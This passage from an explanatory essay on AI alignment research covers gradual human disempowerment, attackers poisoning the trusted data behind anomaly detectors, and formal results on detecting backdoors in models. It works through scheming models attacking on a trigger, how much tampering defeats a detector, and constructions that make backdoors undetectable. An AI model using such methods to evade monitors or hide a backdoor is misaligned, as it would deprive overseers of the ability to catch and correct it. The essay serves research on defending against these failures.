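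According to Kulveit and colleagues, competition would drive the change. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision would lose business to one that lets faster AI systems decide. Companies that profit from the change could use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which would make the change harder to resist. Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay rich but lose their share of influence, as more of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. Alternatively, AI systems might outbid people for land and energy until people could no longer afford necessities.

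Neither check catches the first outcome. People are alive, fed and perhaps wealthier than ever, so camera footage correctly shows them doing well. Suppose that each year people hand over 5 percent of the decisions they still make. They would make 95 percent of their original share after one year, about 60 percent after ten, and about 8 percent after fifty. The change in any single year is small, and a plan that covers one company for one year changes almost nothing.

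Simple questions do reveal the second outcome, since the answer to "Can people afford food?" eventually becomes no. By then, people may have no power to act on it, so Premise 5 fails even though Premise 1 holds. They could ask decades earlier whether their grandchildren will be able to afford food. But an honest AI might not know, and might have to forecast a world so different from its training that its answer wouldn't be trusted under the combined proposal. Even a reliable warning would not show that any one company should stop, because the forecast would be nearly the same whatever that company did.

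### Whether honest AI would prevent it

Honest answers are central to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a published criticism of the paper. The critic agrees that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. Owners of companies and land would still receive income from them after wages had disappeared, and governments could tax AI systems' earnings. If AI systems did what their owners wanted, a small elite would become extremely powerful, which is a different disaster. The critic guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

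The leaders of a few countries and companies would have to let all this happen to themselves. If they had solved alignment, they could ask truthful and extremely capable assistants where their decisions were leading. They would be few enough to reach an agreement, and the process would be slow enough for them to respond. This is close to an argument for the sufficiency claim, since narrow elicitation is supposed to supply truthful answers about where a policy leads, at least when the question is simple.

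The critic then builds the strongest opposing story and finds it more convincing than expected. In this story, about 20 leading AI companies compete in several parts of the world. Businesses gain an advantage from AI systems that spend some of their time on pointless projects of their own, and people adopt beliefs that make this seem acceptable. Most people don't want to hear that they are squandering the future, so they buy AI systems that are accurate wherever anyone can check but play down the long-term danger. Truthful AI is available throughout, but only a shrinking minority uses it.

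In an online exchange, a reader suggested that the paper's story would be much less likely if developers could prevent serious lying and tampering with measurements. One author thought they probably could, but didn't think this settled the matter. Much of the harm from bad business practices and mass manipulation comes from relentless optimisation, without outright lies. And company heads who discover that their company is doing something harmful to keep up with its rivals can stop only their own company.

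Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* He thinks such scenarios treat technology as if it developed by itself while society looked on. In the scenarios he examines, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, every feedback loop makes matters worse. He expects people to notice what is happening, argue about what it means and organise against it, as they have with earlier technologies. The change could then slow, take different paths in different countries, or reverse.

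Jedlička gives a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but not to expect it to end well, since he thinks the resistance could bring major social conflict. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and organise, and answer that the companies and states that gain from replacing people would also have growing influence over what the public believes. Honest AI would matter in the contest over those beliefs if people listened to it.

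### A failure of the claim, or outside it?

One answer is that the claim was never about these harms. Christiano and colleagues left subtle manipulation to a separate solution. The argument from unusual causes concerns disasters that someone conceals, whereas a society can hand its work to machines openly. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. On this view, voters, courts and regulators would have to deal with gradual disempowerment, and a tool that made AI systems honest would still be worth having even if it did not prevent it.

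The other answer is that these harms undermine the reason for thinking simple questions were enough. Leaving the hard questions for later works only if people's later selves still think clearly and have the power to act. If an ad, a chatbot or a change in the air has corrupted their judgement, or if they no longer control anything important, then keeping them safe has not served its purpose, even if the diamond is still on its pedestal.

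The delegation procedure offers some protection, since Christiano and colleagues thought any competent AI would understand that future people would be unhappy to find themselves powerless. But this protection doesn't come from simple answers and flags, and it fails if someone has persuaded those future people to be content.

Overseers could try to detect disempowerment by asking about it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence with no realistic way of ever restoring it. People often delegate decisions, which is harmless while they can take them back. "If the government ordered these systems to stop tomorrow, would they stop?" is a fairly simple question, and an honest "no" would be a useful warning. "Do people still have meaningful influence?" is not simple, because the answer depends on which forms of influence matter and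 whose interests count. For decades, a government might also keep the ability to stop its AI systems while becoming so dependent on them that it would never give the order.

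## Attackers who shape what the detector treats as normal

Overseers define "normal" by what a model did on data they trust. In most cases so far, that data was clean or nearly clean, and nobody had altered the model to mislead the detector. A capable attacker could try to slip tampered examples into the trusted data, or change the model so that a harmful answer seems to come from the normal process. The harmful process might still differ from the normal one, as Premise 3 requires, but Premise 4 would fail if the detector had learned to accept the difference or couldn't find it in a reasonable time.

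### Tampering in the trusted data

Christiano's scoring procedure is guaranteed to catch tampering only if bad reasons make up less than ε of the good-looking results in the trusted data. In the earlier vault example, tampering made up 0.0005 of those results and ε was 0.001.

Suppose an attacker gets more tampering past the people who prepare the data. Now the diamond appears safe because nobody tries to steal it (0.90), because the vault stops a thief (0.098), or because someone has tampered with the cameras (0.002). The overseers don't know this and leave ε at 0.001, so a plausibly good set of reasons must still account for at least 0.999.

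| Set of reasons | Share explained | Plausibly good? |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.000 | Yes |
| No attempt, theft stopped | 0.998 | No |
| No attempt, tampering | 0.902 | No |
| Theft stopped, tampering | 0.100 | No |
| Any one reason alone | 0.900 at most | No |

The only set the overseers accept includes tampering. If a new plan fakes the picture, that set fully explains the result, so the lowest score is 1 and the plan passes.

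As with a scheming model's sabotage, the share of bad cases only has to exceed ε. If every case counts equally, and there are a million trusted cases and an ε of 0.001, an attacker needs to tamper with 1,001 of them. With only 1,000 tampered cases, the detector would still flag every theft of this kind.

The attacker also has to use the same trick in the theft as in the data. Suppose the 2,000 tampered cases used four unrelated tricks equally often, and the explanation listed each trick separately. Each trick would have a share of only 0.0005, so the overseers would keep a set that left it out, and the detector would flag a theft that used it. But if the explanation grouped all four under "someone falsified the picture", the attacker could use any of them.

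Overseers could raise ε, and in this example any value from 0.002 up to just under 0.098 would catch the tampering and still let stopped thefts through. But they don't know how much tampering the data contains, and a larger ε also lets them leave out more honest reasons. If the 0.098 came from 49 separate defences, each with a share of 0.002, no value of ε would separate them from tampering, because the attacker has made tampering exactly as common as each honest defence. All 49 would pass with ε at 0.001, and so would tampering. Raising ε to 0.002 would catch the tampering but also flag every stopped theft, which means 9.8 percent of nights.

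Checking the data helps if the checkers can recognise the trick. If tampering has a share of 0.002, a random sample of 3,000 cases should contain about six tampered ones, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 400. But an attacker would choose a trick that the checkers can't recognise, and a human simulator wouldn't help them. Even clean data might not be enough, because the shares come from an explanation of the model's predictions. If the model expected tampering on 0.2 percent of trusted nights, the overseers would have the same problem.

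The Alignment Research Center's June 2026 account accepts using samples to learn about the outside world, but not about the model. Training has shaped the model to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, whereas nothing has shaped nature that way. An attacker who supplies some of the data undermines this distinction.

### Catching a backdoor in use

An attacker who can't reach the trusted data might plant a backdoor in the model. In November 2022, Christiano proposed detecting such attacks as a test problem for anomaly detectors.

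In his version for the Alignment Research Center, someone trains a model *f* to do a task on a clean dataset and also to output large numbers on a second, "backdoor" dataset. The backdoor hardly changes how the model behaves on clean inputs. The defender has the model and the clean data, and must decide whether the backdoor caused a large output on a new input.

Detecting a planted backdoor is a good test because two clearly different mechanisms produce the same kind of output, and the person who planted the backdoor knows the right answer. The test also works with very small models. Christiano thinks any workable strategy for mechanistic anomaly detection should be able to pass it.

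He expects it to be "radically easier" than finding a dormant backdoor, where the defender has only the model. A model that reads 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible inputs, and the backdoor might respond to just one of them. A defender who has that input can skip the search and examine what the model does while the backdoor is active.

Earlier theoretical work gives some support for this. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, cryptographers showed how to plant a backdoor in a certain kind of model so that nobody could feasibly tell the altered model from an ordinary one, even by reading all its weights. But their paper also describes a defence that averages the model's answers over small random changes to a particular input, which can counter the backdoor on that input if the model's answers vary smoothly.

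Christiano suggests making the test harder by having the defender commit to a detection method before the attacker decides how to insert the backdoor. A defender who moved second could tailor the method to one known backdoor, and its success would be little evidence that it could catch another. In practice, overseers also have to install a detector before they know what attack they will face. An attacker who knows the detector can train the model to evade it, as in the earlier test with disguised activations. If the defender reliably won when moving first, Christiano would see that as meaningful evidence that people can distinguish mechanisms inside a model.

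A backdoor is still more artificial than the distinctions overseers ultimately need to draw, so Christiano also suggests testing detectors on mechanisms that occur naturally in language models. For example, a model might write a story in which a character gets a fact wrong, either because the model hasn't learned the fact or because it predicts that the character would lie. To pass the test, a detector that had seen only the first kind of error would have to flag the lie.

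### The backdoor game

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned backdoor detection into a game and proved when a defender can win it. The players agree on a class of functions that answer yes or no, such as all networks of a certain size. Then:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an honest function *f* from the class and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
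2. Chance picks the trigger, *x*\*, from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It has to give a different answer from *f* on the trigger, and it may differ from *f* on at most a small share η of ordinary inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with an ordinary random input, or *f*\* with the trigger. The defender sees the complete function, can run it on more random inputs, and has to say which pair it is.

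The ε that the paper uses for the share in step 3 is unrelated to the ε used with the trusted data. A defender who guesses wins half the time.

A class of a million combination locks, each of which opens for exactly one six-digit code, shows why the trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose both functions after learning the trigger code, they could use the lock that opens for that code as the "honest" function and a random other lock as the "backdoored" one. In both cases, the defender would receive a lock with a random combination and a code that almost certainly doesn't open it, so no defender could do much better than guess, even with unlimited computing power.

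Under the actual rules, the attacker has to choose the honest lock before seeing the random trigger code. That code almost certainly doesn't open the honest lock, so the backdoored lock has to be the one it opens. The defender tries the code and says "backdoored" if the lock opens, which is almost always right.

### When the defender can win

With unlimited computing power, the result depends on the VC dimension of the class, *d*. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of yes and no answers. For the locks it is 1, because no lock opens for two codes. For neural networks it is roughly similar to the number of parameters. The best defender wins with probability

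max(½, 1 − Θ(*d*η)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can therefore be nearly certain of winning only if η is much smaller than 1/*d*.

The defender's strategy is to rebuild the honest function from the suspect one:

1. Run the suspect function on a random sample of inputs, small enough that it probably contains none of the altered answers.
2. Learn a new function from that sample, and record its answer on the input in question.
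3. Repeat with new samples and take a majority vote.
4. Say "backdoored" if the majority disagrees with the suspect function.

Suppose *d* is 1,000 and the attacker can change one answer in a million. In Christiano and colleagues' proof, the defender would use samples of about 200,000 inputs. Each sample has at most a one-in-five chance of containing an altered answer, and the voting greatly reduces the effect of those that do. The learned functions are wrong on at most about 0.5 percent of inputs, and the proof bounds the defender's chance of losing at about 1.5 percent. If the attacker could change one answer in a thousand, the samples would have to shrink to about 200 inputs, too few to guarantee anything for this class.

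The learning method in that proof takes exponential time. But if an algorithm can learn the class efficiently, meaning in time that grows like a fixed power of the problem's size, the same voting strategy gives an efficient defence, provided η is small enough.

Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. If the inputs are random bits, one in 2ᵏ of them reaches a given leaf at depth *k*. Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth *j* in the honest tree and one at depth *k* in the backdoored tree. The two trees disagree in the same way on every input that has the same results on those tests, and such inputs make up at least one in 2ʲ⁺ᵏ. An attacker who may change the output on only one input in 2⁶⁰ therefore needs at least one of the two leaves to be at depth 30 or more. In a tree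 with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million gets that deep, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in the backdoored tree.

The defender runs the tree once and rejects the input if it reaches an unusually deep leaf. Christiano and colleagues call this defence *mechanistic* because it examines how the function reached its answer, without running the function on any other input. The defence is a small, proven example of what ARC hopes to do for the vault.

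### An attack made of ordinary steps

Mechanistic defences are harder to find for functions more complex than trees. One obvious idea is to check each small step of a computation and flag an input if any step behaves unusually. Thomas Read, who helped with the paper, found a backdoor that defeats this check.

The inputs are switches, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. The honest formula gives "on" when the last two are both on. The backdoored one starts with a running value *r* = *x*₁ and then, for each *k* from 2 to *n* − 1, replaces it with

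(*r* or (*x*ₙ and *x*ₖ)) and *x*ₖ.

When *x*ₙ is on, *r* copies the latest switch, so it is often on. When *x*ₙ is off, *r* stays on only if every switch so far is on. The two formulas therefore disagree only when every switch except the last is on. With 31 switches, that is one setting in about two billion. Yet on that setting, each step of the backdoored formula handles a combination of values that it also handles on at least one in eight random inputs.

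The trigger is rare only because it requires many ordinary steps to happen together. A detector that scored each step separately would flag nothing, even though the formula as a whole is doing something rare. Christiano and colleagues suggest rewriting the formula before checking it. An equivalent version contains the condition "*x*₁ to *x*ₙ₋₁ are all on", which is visibly rare. Doing the same for a trained network would require finding a simpler description of what it does, which is much like the explanation ARC was already looking for.

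### When no fast defender can win

Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient method can defend the broadest class, Boolean circuits of polynomial size. These are networks of simple logical operations whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Boolean circuits can express essentially anything a neural network can. The proof makes two standard cryptographic assumptions. The first is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that programs can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can distinguish the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically.

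The attacker starts with a function whose answers look like coin tosses to anyone without a secret key. The honest function is a scrambled program containing that key. To make the backdoored function, the attacker replaces the key with a "punctured" one, which works on every input except the trigger and reveals nothing about the answer there. The attacker then writes the opposite answer for the trigger into the program and scrambles it.

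The proof compares both programs with a third, which has the punctured key but the correct answer written in. This third program behaves exactly like the honest one, so the scrambling hides the difference between them. The backdoored program differs from the third in only one answer, and without the original key either answer looks random. An efficient defender can therefore do only negligibly better than guessing.

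A defender with unlimited time could still win, since the backdoor changes only one answer and the VC dimension of these circuits grows much more slowly than the number of inputs. The harmful case in this construction has a different mechanism, roughly as Premise 3 requires, but Premise 4 fails because no detector can find the difference in a reasonable time.

### What the proofs mean for trained networks

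Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for scheming. The honest function stands for a model that really is cooperative, the backdoored function for a schemer, and the trigger for an input on which the schemer attacks. The condition that the two functions rarely differ seems reasonable here. The Alignment Research Center argues that if a schemer differed from a cooperative model too often, ordinary training would detect and correct it.

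The voting strategy still doesn't transfer well to schemers. It works because the trigger was picked by chance, so a fresh sample is unlikely to include it and the rebuilt function will probably give the honest answer. A schemer's trigger comes from its own reasoning about whether it is in training. Rebuilding the model with more training could also produce another schemer, since similar training produced the first one. The Alignment Research Center adds that other ways of finding a more "normal" version of a model might also fail, because planning towards a goal may be a simple and general strategy that these methods favour.

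The theorem's negative result is also limited. It rules out a detector that works efficiently on every circuit, but it doesn't show that anyone's network contains an undetectable attack, because ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a scrambled program with a punctured key. A trained network might be scrambled in a looser sense, since researchers still understand little of what happens inside one.

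Unlike the defender in the game, overseers can also watch the model being trained. A defender who had the original key could easily detect the backdoor by computing the honest answer for the trigger and comparing it with the function's answer. Watching training might similarly reveal what is hidden in the finished weights, which is one reason ARC wants to record a model's structure as it forms.

The Alignment Research Center proposes several versions of the game that would be closer to real training. The honest function could come from training on a dataset, the attacker could have limited computing power, or the defender could see a record of the attacker's computation. The attacker could also choose the trigger, as long as it met a condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

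### Backdoors planted through training data

An attacker who can only add examples to the training data may have much less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose trigger is a rule that many inputs can satisfy. The model gets information about the rule only from the labels, which mark the training examples that should set off the backdoor.

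If training on those labels produces a working backdoor, the training procedure has learned the rule from examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples from the same source could learn it by running the same procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way. Keeping a key secret doesn't help the attacker, because the key can influence the model only through the labels.

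Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, the model read a list of 16 numbers, and the trigger depended on the number at one secret position. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed the rule with 0.86 to 0.94 accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 0.85 to 0.93 accuracy. When the rule depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both sides stayed at about 0.5, which is chance. The attacker's models had largely memorised their training examples but couldn't apply the rule to new ones.

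The problem for Premise 4 is that the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and overseers may have none before the first attack. Kaneko also tested a defender who had to find likely triggers by examining the backdoored model. This worked when the trigger combined up to eight secret phrases, although it usually took about three times as many examples when there were more than two phrases. It mostly failed with ten. The defender also knew what hostile answer to look for, which overseers might not.

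Kaneko's result therefore limits an attacker who poisons data, but not one who can edit the weights or interfere with the randomness used in training. It also doesn't cover a scheming model, since nobody labelled its training examples according to when it should attack.

### Two causes with no fast test between them

The circuit theorem depends on an attacker who scrambles a program. In 2022, Christiano asked whether two causes could be impossible to distinguish efficiently even without an attacker. His main example was the Fermat test, which both primes and the rare Carmichael numbers pass, for different reasons.

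Better tests let a defender tell Carmichael numbers from primes. Among the possible remainders after dividing by a prime, only 1 and the prime minus 1 have squares that leave a remainder of 1. But for 561, the smallest Carmichael number, 67 also has this property, since 67² is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1. So 561 can't be prime. The Miller–Rabin test finds numbers like 67 by checking the intermediate steps of a calculation much like the Fermat test's.

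So it is possible to tell the two causes apart, but ARC's post emphasises that someone still has to find the test. People knew the Fermat test long before they found a reliable replacement in the 1970s. Training might likewise produce a predictor that relies on something like the Fermat test, while the better test is more complex and harder to learn. Christiano hoped for an automatic way to turn the weaker test into a stronger one with a small change, such as randomising certain parts. He knew of no obvious way to do this, and thought finding one for primes would make him noticeably more optimistic about the general problem.

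No efficient method could tell two causes apart if the difference between them lay in a fact that affects the model's output but that neither the model nor any other quick calculation works out. Many calculations in mathematics depend on facts they don't work out. The result of the Fermat test depends on whether a number has smaller factors, but the test doesn't find them. Another calculation can show that everyone in a group can be paired with a suitable partner without showing who goes with whom. Christiano knew of no pair of causes that couldn't be separated efficiently, but he didn't consider this strong evidence that every pair can be. That claim would have to hold for every kind of computation, and nobody had defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough to search properly for a counterexample.

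The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since made a related question more precise in *A computational no-coincidence principle*, which starts from Timothy Gowers's observation that mathematicians expect an outrageous coincidence to have a reason. For example, they believe that every digit appears equally often in π, although nobody has proved it, because they see no reason why it shouldn't. ARC proposes a formal version of this principle for a restricted setting. Even if this conjecture is true, it wouldn't solve the problem of sensor tampering, because overseers would still need to find the explanation for a good-looking result and work out whether it explains a real success or a fake one.

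Failure here would be worse than a failure of anomaly detection. If no efficient test can recognise tampering, training can't produce a reporter that recognises it, however strongly it rewards honesty, and better tools for reading the model wouldn't help either.

Christiano suggests that overseers could make sensors so hard to falsify that doing the job honestly is easier. They could also reject any plan whose records contained something suspicious that an honest AI could have avoided, without having to prove that tampering took place. He finds it hard to imagine a human rebellion in the modern world succeeding without leaving a trace. But a sensor's reading is just an entry in a dataset, and an AI that had already won could erase or rewrite it.

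A less demanding goal is to make sensors that nobody could falsify by accident. A successful attack would then require a system deliberately looking for ways to tamper, and that system might have to distinguish tampering from honest work even if the predictor couldn't. Christiano considers this last step the weak point, because a system might find plans that work without representing why they work. But he couldn't easily turn the prime-number example into a case where this happens, which suggests it may be a separate problem.

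His last suggestion is to check whether the AI understands what is happening. The Fermat test works without any understanding of prime numbers, but it would be strange if a model could predict human faces in detail with no more understanding than that of the people behind them. Being prime may be an unusually simple property, whereas a person in a room has many parts and effects that a good predictor must track. Overseers could measure how hard it is for the AI to answer questions about the world honestly, and treat a sudden increase in difficulty as a warning.
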